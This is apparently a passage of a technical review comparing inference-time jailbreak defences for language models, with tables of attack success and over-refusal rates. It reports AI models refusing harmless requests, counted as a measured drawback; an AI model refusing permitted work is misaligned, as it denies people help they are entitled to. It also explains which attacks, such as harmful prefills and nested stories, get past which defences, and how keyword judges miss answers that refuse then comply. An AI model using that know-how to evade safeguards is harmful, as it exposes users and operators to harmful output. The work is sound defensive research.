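Xu and colleagues tested five open models with about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin, an "uncensored" model based on Llama 2. The six attacks were a suffix attack, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, a rewriting attack, a set of red-team prompts, a template that nests stories inside one another, and a collection of templates from the internet. For the first three attacks, they generated prompts for each model from 50 AdvBench requests. They also sent the models plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, a set of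 330 harmful instructions.

The six baselines were the perplexity filter, paraphrasing, retokenization, Self-Reminder, ICD with one example, and Self-Examination. A keyword judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so off-topic answers can be wrongly counted as successes. GPT-4 also scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table shows the results for Vicuna, with the keyword judge's attack success rate (ASR) first and the average GPT-4 score in brackets.

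| Defence | Suffix | Genetic | Rewriting | Nested stories | Red-team prompts | Online templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (4.70) | 88% (4.92) | 88% (4.66) | 100% (3.62) | 83% (4.18) | 40% (3.63) |
| Perplexity filter | 0% (1.02) | 88% (4.92) | 88% (4.66) | 100% (3.62) | 83% (4.18) | 40% (3.63) |
| Self-Examination | 12% (1.40) | 4% (1.14) | 12% (1.60) | 88% (3.00) | 16% (1.44) | 12% (1.44) |
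| Paraphrasing | 20% (1.80) | 70% (3.32) | 26% (2.02) | 100% (3.60) | 58% (3.15) | 32% (2.31) |
| Retokenization | 42% (1.58) | 76% (2.62) | 76% (3.76) | 100% (3.16) | 72% (3.80) | 53% (2.58) |
| Self-Reminder | 42% (2.76) | 70% (4.64) | 48% (2.72) | 100% (3.66) | 45% (2.75) | 35% (3.55) |
| ICD | 70% (3.86) | 80% (4.50) | 54% (3.22) | 100% (3.96) | 47% (2.80) | 38% (3.56) |
| SafeDecoding | 4% (1.12) | 0% (1.08) | 4% (1.22) | 0% (1.08) | 9% (1.34) | 5% (1.44) |

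SafeDecoding was the only defence that worked against all six attacks, according to both judges. Most of the baselines did little against nested stories. ICD did much worse against suffixes than in its creators' test, where one example had cut Vicuna's ASR to 12%. One likely reason is that that test used suffixes found on other models, while Xu and colleagues generated theirs for Vicuna.

Without a defence, Llama 2 was less vulnerable, with an ASR of 32% for suffixes, 18% for rewriting, 10% for nested stories and at most 2% for the other attacks. SafeDecoding reduced the ASR to 4% for rewriting and 0% for the rest. ICD reduced it to 0% for all six attacks, so SafeDecoding is preferable on this model only if it has smaller drawbacks.

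Xu and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers to varied tasks from 1 to 10, and with 800 instructions from Just-Eval, which uses a scale of 1 to 5. They measured speed as the average time per token with the defence divided by the time without it. The next table gives the MT-Bench scores, which they reported for only some of the defences, and the time ratios.

| Defence | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Llama 2 | Time ratio, Vicuna | Time ratio, Llama 2 |
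|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.70 | 6.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity filter | – | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Self-Reminder | – | – | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| ICD | 6.81 | 3.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Retokenization | – | – | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| SafeDecoding | 6.63 | 6.07 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Self-Examination | 6.48 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrasing | 5.76 | 5.52 | 1.80 | 2.15 |

SafeDecoding made both models only slightly less helpful, lowering the average Just-Eval score from 4.34 to 4.30 on Vicuna and from 4.45 to 4.32 on Llama 2, but ICD made Llama 2 much less helpful. Self-Examination's very low score may partly reflect the prompt Xu and colleagues used, which puts the question of whether the text is harmful before the text itself. That order had produced many false alarms with Llama 2 in the method's original test.

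The small slowdown is expected because the expert runs for only two tokens. In a 100-token answer, two extra runs add about 2% to the generation time if each takes as long as a normal step. The percentage is higher for shorter answers.

Xu and colleagues also tested the expert by itself on Vicuna, which provides a matched-training control. It stopped most attacks, with ASRs of 8% for both suffixes and the genetic algorithm, 18% for rewriting and 0% for nested stories. But it also refused many harmless requests and scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for much of the safety gain, while the decoding rule recovers nearly all of the lost helpfulness. Using the expert as a classifier worked far less well, with nested stories still succeeding 98% of the time.

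Results on the other three models were more mixed, and Xu and colleagues ran no baselines on them. On Guanaco and Falcon, SafeDecoding reduced ASRs from between 59% and 100% to 18% or less. On Dolphin, the rewriting attack still succeeded 64% of the time and the nested-story attack 100% of the time. Dolphin refused so rarely that Xu and colleagues had to change its system prompt to collect refusals for the expert. Some of Dolphin's improvement may also come from weaker attacks, because the undefended figures for three attacks use prompts made for Dolphin, while the defended figures use prompts made for Llama 2.

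In tests on Vicuna, raising $\alpha$ above 3 or m above 2 made little difference. For c, the results levelled off at 7, slightly above the default of 5. With top-p sampling, the ASR rose somewhat as p increased, because sampling sometimes picked the harmful tokens that the rule had made less likely.

These attacks all targeted the models rather than the decoding rule. An attacker who knew the rule might do better, and Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing $\alpha$ and $m$ at random could counter this.

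### What a change to two tokens can control

In 31 of 250 responses (12.4%), the model refused and then complied. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare and do not say which models or attacks produced them. In one example, Guanaco apologises for being unable to write the requested story but then offers a general overview of it.

SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, which may be just "I am". The original model, which the attack was designed to influence, writes the rest. That model usually completes a refusal once it has started one, but nothing in the method enforces this. The keyword judge misses answers that start with a refusal and then comply, because it counts any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe. For nested stories on Guanaco, the keyword-based ASR was 2%, while the GPT-4 score was 2.54. Testers should therefore read or score the whole answer.

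The same limit is clearer when the start of a harmful answer is prefilled. Wang, Zhu and Cheng began Llama-2-7B's answers with 10, 20 and 40 harmful tokens. The ASRs were 33.0%, 34.2% and 34.5% without a defence, and 33.9%, 34.5% and 33.3% with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding made almost no difference on Llama-2-13B or Vicuna either. The expert model had learnt to refuse at the start of an answer, so its predictions probably differed little from the original model's once a harmful answer was under way.

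*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv et al., 2026) repeated the prefill test on newer models. With 10-token prefills, Llama 3.1's ASR was 50.0% without SafeDecoding and 52.4% with it. SafeDecoding was built for weaker models, and it made Qwen3-8B, which already resisted most prefills, less safe, raising its ASR from 2.7% to 11.8%.

Shen and colleagues also tested SafeDecoding with different experts. With the standard expert, suffix attacks on Vicuna never succeeded. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time with an expert trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and 92% of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter expert. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that their own method's advantage comes from the algorithm rather than the expert. The results also show how much SafeDecoding depends on an expert trained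 on the model's own refusals. Anyone who substitutes another expert is testing a different and possibly much weaker baseline.

Later tests also found drawbacks that MT-Bench and Just-Eval had not revealed. On XSTest, Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7B's over-refusal rate from 20.0% to 28.4%, as judged by a language model. When measured by keyword matching, the rate rose from 26.8% to 65.6%. Shen and colleagues found that SafeDecoding lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 21.5% to 10.5% for Vicuna and from 81.5% to 68.7% for Llama 3.1. They blame this partly on correcting every token uniformly, although the original method corrects only two. If they did correct every token, their figures are for a stronger intervention than the one Xu and colleagues tested.

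### Self-Contrastive Decoding

Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD) uses nearly the same arithmetic as SafeDecoding for the opposite purpose, reducing needless refusals. Shi, Wang and colleagues published it in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* in January 2024, slightly before SafeDecoding, so the two are parallel developments, although later papers often group them together.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 300 harmless questions containing alarming words and checked them by hand. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 45.7% of them, GPT-3.5 36.0% and GPT-4 15.3%. They also traced how much each word affected a model's judgement of safety and found that "kill" had a similar influence whether the target was a person or a computer process. A system prompt that stressed safety made this influence stronger.

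Self-CD measures the effect of such a prompt and then removes some or all of it. At each token, the model runs once with the safety prompt, giving the output $y$, and once without it, giving $y'$. The next token comes from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(y - \alpha\,(y - y')\bigr).$$

The expression in brackets equals $y + \alpha(y' - y)$, which has the same form as SafeDecoding's rule, except that the model without the safety prompt replaces the cautious expert. When $\alpha$ is 1, the safety prompt has no effect. Higher values push the model further away from refusing.

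Shi and colleagues describe $y$ as a probability distribution, but anyone implementing the method should probably use logits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so applying softmax to them over a whole vocabulary would make them almost equal. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a token with a probability of 1 would end up with less than 0.01%.

Self-CD needs no training or second model, but it runs the model twice for every token. According to Shi and colleagues, it reduced refusals by 20% on average with almost no effect on safety. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that a fixed rule cannot both maintain safety and reduce over-refusal, because Self-CD always subtracts the tendency to refuse and SafeDecoding always adds to it, whatever the request. A method that achieves both would have to adapt to each request or to the answer as it develops.

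### SafeInfer

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, combine a change to the model's hidden states with a change to its token probabilities. For the first part, they show the model harmful questions with safe answers and average the outputs of the attention heads that respond most to such examples. Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Adding up these averages gives a safety vector $SV$, which the method adds to the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

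$$h' = h + \gamma\,SV.$$

The strength $\gamma$ needs tuning. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) reports that the ASR and the over-refusal measure were both lowest at $\gamma$ of around 0.5.

The second part uses a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, the reverse of SafeDecoding's expert. Let $M$ be the next-token distribution of the model after the vector has been added, and $U$ that of the harmful model. SafeInfer combines them by taking the larger probability for each token and rescaling, and then subtracts a share $\lambda$ of the result:

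$$C(x) = \frac{\max\bigl(M(x),\,U(x)\bigr)}{\sum_w \max\bigl(M(w),\,U(w)\bigr)}, \qquad M_{\text{safe}}(x) = M(x) - \lambda\,C(x).$$

Where $M$ is at least as large as $U$, the subtraction shrinks every token's score by the same proportion, so the order of those tokens does not change. It reduces the scores of tokens that the harmful model favours more.

For example, suppose $M$ gives "Sure" 0.5, "I" 0.4 and all other tokens combined 0.1, while $U$ gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The larger value in each pair is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and these are divided by their sum, 1.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, "Sure" drops to 0.18 and "I" to 0.26, so "I" now has the higher value. As with SafeDecoding, some values can become negative if $\lambda$ is high enough.

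The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 on harmful requests without a jailbreak. HarmEval is a set of about 550 questions that Banerjee and colleagues wrote themselves.

| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | TechHazardQA | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Self-CD | 3.3% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| SafeInfer, vector only | 14.6% | 23.6% | 45.6% | 14.6% |
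| SafeInfer, decoding only | 1.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| SafeInfer, both parts | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the decoding component. The vector alone helped much less, and on TechHazardQA the attack success rate (ASR) was slightly higher with it than with no defence. On AdvBench, decoding alone did better than the full method.

Self-CD's low ASRs are surprising for a method designed to reduce refusals. One possible explanation is that the undefended model had no safety prompt. With an $\alpha$ below 1, Self-CD keeps part of the effect of its own safety prompt, so it could refuse more often than a model that never had one.

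The undefended figures also differ sharply from those in other papers. Banerjee and colleagues measured an ASR of 49.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, while Xu and colleagues measured 2% and Wang, Zhu and Cheng 0%. Differences in system prompts and judges may explain this. Xu and colleagues, for instance, included Llama 2's long standard prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Methods can therefore be compared only within a single table, so SafeInfer's 3.6% cannot be compared with the 1% reported for SafeDecoding in its original paper.

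SafeInfer requires access to the hidden states, as well as a second model of the same family that the operator has to train to answer harmful questions and then store securely. SafeDecoding's expert doesn't pose this security risk.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Wang, Zhu and Cheng designed Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) to keep a model safe even after it has begun a harmful answer. Its expert is the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, which they trained on harmful openings followed by refusals. The small model also speeds up the large one through speculative sampling, in which the small model drafts three tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the check rejects a token, SSD replaces it and discards the drafted tokens after it.

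Simply using TinyLlama as SafeDecoding's expert did not work well. A low $\alpha$ gave too little protection against prefills, and a high one damaged the large model's maths. SSD therefore switches between two ways of choosing tokens, depending on how often the models agree. It divides the answer into blocks of $b$ tokens and calculates a match ratio for each block:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} I(n),$$

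where $I(n)$ is 1 if the software accepted the small model's draft for token $n$, and 0 otherwise. The blocks have seven tokens and the threshold starts at 0.6. Six accepted drafts give a ratio of 0.86, which suggests an ordinary request. Two give 0.29, which suggests that the large model is complying while the small one is trying to refuse.

While the ratio is high, SSD considers tokens that are likely under both models, as SafeDecoding does. If none of the large model's top few tokens are on that shared list, SSD uses the large model's list instead, so that the small model cannot remove good answers. When the ratio is low, SSD considers the top ten tokens from each model. This matters after a harmful opening, when refusal words may be too unlikely under the large model to appear on a shared list.

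Both modes use SafeDecoding's formula for the token values. For the Llama 2 models, $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the first mode and 0.8 in the second, so neither mode can produce a negative value. Vicuna needs a larger $\alpha$ of 2 in the second mode.

SSD always starts in the first mode and checks the match ratio only after seven tokens, so some harmful text can appear before it can switch modes. Anyone reproducing SSD will also find that the appendix reverses the switching rule, selecting the shared list when the match ratio is low. The main text gives the version that makes sense.

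SSD cut Llama-2-7B's attack success rate (ASR) from about a third to 3.6%, 5.8% and 9.7% for harmful prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Fine-tuning the large model directly on the same kind of data gave 1.2%, 4.5% and 10.0%, so using the small expert achieved most of the same benefit. On Vicuna, SSD did better than direct fine-tuning, with an ASR of 10.9% compared with 20.6% for the 10-token prefill.

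SafeDecoding was still better against attacks in the prompt. On Vicuna, suffix attacks succeeded 10% of the time with SSD and 0% with SafeDecoding, and rewriting attacks succeeded 18% and 4% of the time. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest that this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. The ranking of the two methods depends on whether the test includes prefills.

SSD hardly increased needless refusals on Llama-2-7B. The over-refusal rate on XSTest was 20.8%, compared with 20.0% for the undefended model. SSD also reduced the time per token by 8% to 29%, most on the 13-billion-parameter model. On that model, however, the GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, while SafeDecoding kept it at 31.5. SSD needs only one extra model, which must use the same vocabulary as the large one.

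Shen and colleagues ran SSD themselves and did not reproduce some of these results. For the three prefill lengths on Vicuna, they measured ASRs of 26.4%, 32.1% and 30.0%, two to three times the original figures. On Llama 3.1, SSD kept the ASR below 5%, but the share of XSTest prompts that the model handled wrongly rose from 15.6% to 31.6%.

### Deciding when to intervene

Shen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and found no fixed value that gave both good safety and good helpfulness. Their own method, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), makes two separate decisions. Before answering, the large model rates the request for severity and other signs of risk. The rating sets $\alpha$ to either 0.9 or 0.1 for the whole answer. A running total then determines at which tokens the small expert can intervene:

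$$v_t = \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\Bigr)v_{t-1} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \bigl|p(x) - p'(x)\bigr|.$$

The last term is 0 when the two models agree completely and 1 when their predictions have nothing in common. In the invented example for SafeDecoding, it would be about 0.74 for the harmful request and 0.04 for the harmless one, counting only the listed tokens. The total $v_t$ keeps part of its earlier value, set by $\tau$, so repeated small disagreements add up. When the total passes a threshold, NGSD corrects the current token and resets the total. *SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, gets a similar signal by comparing two small models, one of them fine-tuned for safety.

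On Vicuna, NGSD kept the ASR between 3.9% and 8.5% for all three prefill lengths and at 4% for suffix attacks. It therefore handled both kinds of attack, on which SafeDecoding and SSD had differed. Its GSM8K accuracy was 17.8%, better than SafeDecoding's 10.5% and SSD's 13.6% but below the undefended model's 21.5%. NGSD did less well with harmless requests on Llama 3.1, where the share of XSTest prompts handled wrongly rose from 15.6% to 21.8%. It also has to run the expert at every token to measure the disagreement, even when the method leaves the answer unchanged.

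## Methods that read or change the model's internal state

Most methods in this section read or change hidden states, the intermediate lists of numbers a model computes before its token probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer takes the token's list of 4,096 numbers, computes an update and adds it to the list.

### Steering towards refusal

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the hidden state at a chosen layer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use the standard recipe for refusals. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, record the hidden states just after each instruction, and subtract one average from the other:

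$$s = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s.$$

If hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, $s$ would be (2, 0). With a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5, a hidden state of (1, 4) would become (2, 4). A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more likely to refuse, and a negative one makes it more likely to comply. SafeInfer's safety vector is a variant of this idea.

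The steering layer and strength have to suit the model. Cheng and colleagues got the best vectors from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen3 8B. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering raised refusals strongly in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and less in a Gemma model. *PatchBench* (2026) chose the strength on a validation set, but applying steering to every request still noticeably harmed answers to harmless prompts.

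A fixed strength also handles varied attacks poorly. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some attacks move the hidden state further from refusal than others and need a stronger push, which would cause needless refusals on other requests. AdaSteer calculates a strength for each request from its position along the refusal direction, and adds a second vector that pushes harmless requests towards compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average ASR over seven attacks fell from 61.9% to 8.1%, and the over-refusal rate (ORR) fell from 5.6% to about 2%, but on Qwen2.5-7B the ORR rose from 5.0% to 8.9%. The paper says it fits the strengths by logistic regression, but its printed formula is linear, so anyone rebuilding AdaSteer should check the code.

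Researchers also disagree about whether one direction is enough. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence, some of which points to several independent refusal directions.

### TrajGuard

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states without changing them. They found that a disguised harmful prompt often resembles harmless prompts inside the model. As the model writes out the harmful content, its hidden states move towards those of openly harmful requests. This shift took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B, but almost none in Vicuna-7B.

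TrajGuard needs no training, but it does need reference data. Liu and colleagues used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At each of eight layers, they compressed the hidden states and calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each group. The distance of a new compressed state $z$ from group $C$, and the resulting risk score, are

$$d_C = (z-\mu_C)^\top \Sigma_C^{-1}(z-\mu_C), \qquad r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}.$$

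In one dimension, suppose the harmless mean is 0, the harmful mean is 4 and both variances are 1. A state at 1 scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a state at 3 scores 9 − 1 = 8.

As the model generates an answer, TrajGuard averages the scores over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, then averages across layers and smooths the result over time. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and a judge model reads the prompt and the partial answer. If the judge finds them unsafe, TrajGuard ends the answer. Otherwise, it resets the score and lets the model continue. In the main test, each protected model acted as its own judge.

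Across 12 attacks, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. The guard model Qwen3Guard let through 7% to 9% of attacks on the same models, although it checked only the prompts. The comparison would have been fairer if Qwen3Guard had also checked the answers, since TrajGuard's judge sees part of each answer. The test counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the maximum harm score of 5, so partly harmful answers counted as safe.

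The undefended Vicuna refused 37.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, and TrajGuard raised that by 1.5 percentage points. It also added 5.2 milliseconds per token. Without the judge, false positives rose by 18.4 points. Detection typically took 18 to 33 tokens, but about 86 for attacks that nest stories inside one another. A service that streams its answers would already have shown those tokens to the user.

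### Probing for a disclaimer

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeProbing, which builds on the observation that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving a harmful answer. As the model generates an answer, SafeProbing tests at certain points how likely a disclaimer would be. It reads token probabilities rather than hidden states, but the signal never appears in the answer.

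At a random 20% of tokens, the software appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer. It then computes the average negative log-probability of the words "illegal and unethical":

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(d_i \mid \text{prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is"}, d_{<i}),$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the tokens of that phrase. If $L$ falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token, a fixed refusal replaces the answer.

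Checking an answer while the model generates it works much better than checking at the end. In one harmful answer, $L$ was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 in the harmful part, and 5.29 after closing remarks about security. For one automated attack on Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the finished answer left an ASR of 71.2%. Checking 5% of tokens reduced it to 6.9%, and checking 20% reduced it to 4.0%.

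The original model writes the answer, and a copy fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples checks it. Most of the protection remains without this fine-tuning. Across three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 9.7% when the original model checked its own answers and 6.9% when the fine-tuned copy checked them. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 12.6% and 2.2%.

SafeProbing reduced the average ASR across all seven attacks from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral-7B. Self-Examination, an older method in which a model checks the finished answer, reduced it to 19.9% and 6.4%. With SafeProbing, the two models refused 18 and 11 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Generation took 1.48 times as long when SafeProbing checked 20% of tokens and 1.12 times as long when it checked 5%, compared with 1.30 times for Self-Examination. SafeProbing was less reliable on some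 other models, with one attack that disguises the request succeeding 25% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B. The software picks the tokens to check at random, so testers should repeat each run.

### How TERM works

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, change hidden states without using a steering vector. Their method, short for Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation, monitors the model's attention. To process a token, each attention head in a layer distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. TERM measures how evenly a head spreads this weight over $K$ tokens:

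$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

This entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 1 when every token has an equal share. For four tokens with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.12. TERM then works as follows:

1. Before the answer starts, average the entropy over the last tokens of the prompt and all heads in one layer. This is the prompt's own level, $H_{\text{base}}$.
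2. At each step $t$ of the answer, compute the same average over the most recent tokens, $H_t$. The deviation is $\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small margin.
3. Divide the deviation by its typical recent size and convert it to an activation $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$v_t = (1-\alpha)v_{t-1} + \alpha(\Delta H_t)^2, \qquad u_t = \frac{\Delta H_t}{\sqrt{\max(v_t, \epsilon)}}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(u_t - \tau)}}.$$

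Here $u_t$ is the rescaled deviation, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the typical size adapts, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how sharply the activation rises, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

4. Add the activation to a running control signal, which starts at 0: $C_t = \rho C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\eta_t$.
5. Use the signal to scale the layer's update for the most recent tokens:

$$\omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\,-1,\,1), \qquad h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}).$$

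When $\omega_t$ is 1, the layer works normally. At 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts the update it would normally add.

With the reference settings of $\beta = 9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the update falls to zero when $C_t$ reaches 0.11 and reverses completely at 0.22. A single activation near 1 raises $C_t$ from 0 to 0.5, so one token can trigger a full reversal. If the activations then drop to 0, the update returns to 86% of its normal size five tokens later. The method therefore mostly reacts abruptly to the last few tokens instead of gradually accumulating evidence.

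### TERM's comparison with seven baselines

Dang and colleagues tested three main models against seven attacks: role-play, automatically evolved prompts, ciphers, suffixes, a mixed collection, other languages and nested scenarios. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and on OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions from the Self-CD paper. GPT-4o judged the answers.

Two of the baselines work during decoding. Self-CD reduces needless refusals, while ROSE pushes the model away from the answers it would give under a deliberately unsafe prompt. The other five use steering:

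- Jailbreak Antidote changes only a small part of the hidden state.
- Surgical removes a direction associated with false refusals.
- InferAligner takes its vectors from a separate safety-trained model.
- CAST steers only when the request meets a condition.
- AdaSteer varies the strength for each request.

The table gives the average ASR, followed by the average ORR. Dang and colleagues report the defence success rate, which is 100% minus the ASR.

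| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 5.6% | 58.6% / 5.0% | 69.7% / 13.7% |
| ROSE | 20.1% / 9.5% | 55.0% / 3.0% | 49.1% / 18.3% |
| Self-CD | 45.0% / 6.3% | 62.4% / 4.0% | 68.4% / 14.8% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4% / 8.6% | 30.4% / 6.8% | 58.4% / 16.7% |
| Surgical | 24.3% / 17.6% | 60.0% / 4.8% | 21.0% / 9.4% |
| InferAligner | 28.1% / 19.5% | 34.1% / 6.6% | 29.3% / 25.6% |
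| CAST | 36.6% / 5.0% | 58.0% / 4.4% | 65.9% / 18.1% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% / 2.1% | 8.3% / 8.9% | 14.1% / 7.2% |
| TERM | 3.0% / 1.4% | 1.6% / 0.6% | 10.7% / 6.8% |

TERM has the lowest average ASR and ORR on all three models, but the comparison may be less reliable because Dang and colleagues probably copied attack figures from the 2025 AdaSteer paper instead of running the baselines again. The attack figures for the undefended models and all seven baselines match that paper's, except for one undefended result. Dang and colleagues nevertheless describe the test conditions as matched.

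Much of TERM's apparent gain on cipher attacks may come from differences in the prompts or the judging between the two sets of tests. In the comparison, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B fails against every cipher attack. Yet two weakened versions of TERM blocked 99% of the cipher attacks on that model, even though they stopped none of the role-play attacks. Nine other models that Dang and colleagues ran without a defence blocked 91% to 99%. Without the cipher attack, TERM's average ASR is 3.3% on Llama, compared with 6.5% for AdaSteer, and 1.3% on Qwen, compared with 7.7%. On Gemma, the two methods are nearly equal, at 12.5% for TERM and 12.3% for AdaSteer.

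A further comparison with *AlphaSteer* (2025), another steering method, covers six of the attacks. On Gemma, AlphaSteer had a lower ASR than TERM (0.7% vs. 10.8%) but refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts (20.8% vs. 5.2%).

The nine other models provide better evidence, because Dang and colleagues ran each one with and without TERM under the same conditions. The average ASR fell on all nine, by 0.6 to 42.4 percentage points, while the ORR rose on four. Despite the lower averages, some attacks succeeded only with TERM. On Qwen3-14B, these made up 8.6% of all attack prompts, compared with 15.9% that succeeded only without it.

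### Why TERM works is less clear

TERM needs both the prompt's own level and the accumulated signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first raised the ORR from 1.4% to 77.8%, and removing the second raised it to 83.4%. But changing the number of prompt tokens used for the baseline from 2 to 256 left the ASR and ORR exactly the same. This is surprising given how important the baseline is to the method, and a replication should check that the code uses this setting.

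The control signal does not measure harm. When Dang and colleagues used it to detect attacks, treating high values as the warning sign, it caught almost no attacks. A version with its direction adjusted caught 64.9% by the fourth step, compared with 45.5% for plain attention entropy. Reversing a layer's update did move the hidden states of harmful prompts towards refusal and those of harmless prompts away from it, but Dang and colleagues do not fully explain why.

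The layer that TERM changes was chosen partly by testing how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from school maths problems. Many layers separated them almost perfectly, but separation in many layers was close to chance when ordinary harmless instructions replaced the maths problems. The choice of layer also strongly affects refusals. On Llama, changing layer 12 gave an ORR of 1.2% on XSTest, while changing layer 32 gave at least 96%. In the tests of different settings, the reference settings had the lowest or joint-lowest ORR on XSTest. Since XSTest is also part of the main comparison, TERM's low ORR may be somewhat optimistic.

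TERM ran at 94.3% of the undefended model's speed in a test of a version that changes only the newest token, so testers should measure safety and speed with the same version. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.7 points on Llama, 3.8 on Qwen and 0.1 on Gemma. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence to future work.

### What these methods require

| Method | Access during use | Data needed beforehand | Choices to make |
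|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | Change hidden states | Harmful and harmless instructions | Layer, token position, strength |
| TrajGuard | Read hidden states | 18,000 labelled instructions | Layers, window, threshold, judge |
| SafeProbing | Score an inserted phrase | About 1,000 examples for the fine-tuned copy | Phrase, checking rate, threshold |
| TERM | Read attention weights and change a layer's update | Labelled prompts for choosing the layer | Layer, windows, six control settings |

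Most of these methods, and the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, require the model's weights, so they suit open-weight models or a developer protecting its own model. SafeProbing without fine-tuning needs less access, but an online service would still have to provide the probability of a chosen phrase partway through an answer. For all these methods, testers should choose layers and thresholds using data that is not in the final test.

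### Recovery from steering

A model can sometimes recover from a change to its hidden states. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models ordinary questions while steering the models towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a probability question by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake and then gave a mostly relevant answer while the steering was still active.

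With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those cases, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 runs without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text. The measure counted only explicit restarts, so it missed any gradual return to the topic.

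The model could correct itself just by reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues prefilled an unsteered copy with that text, the copy restarted more often than the steered model, in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering made correction harder.

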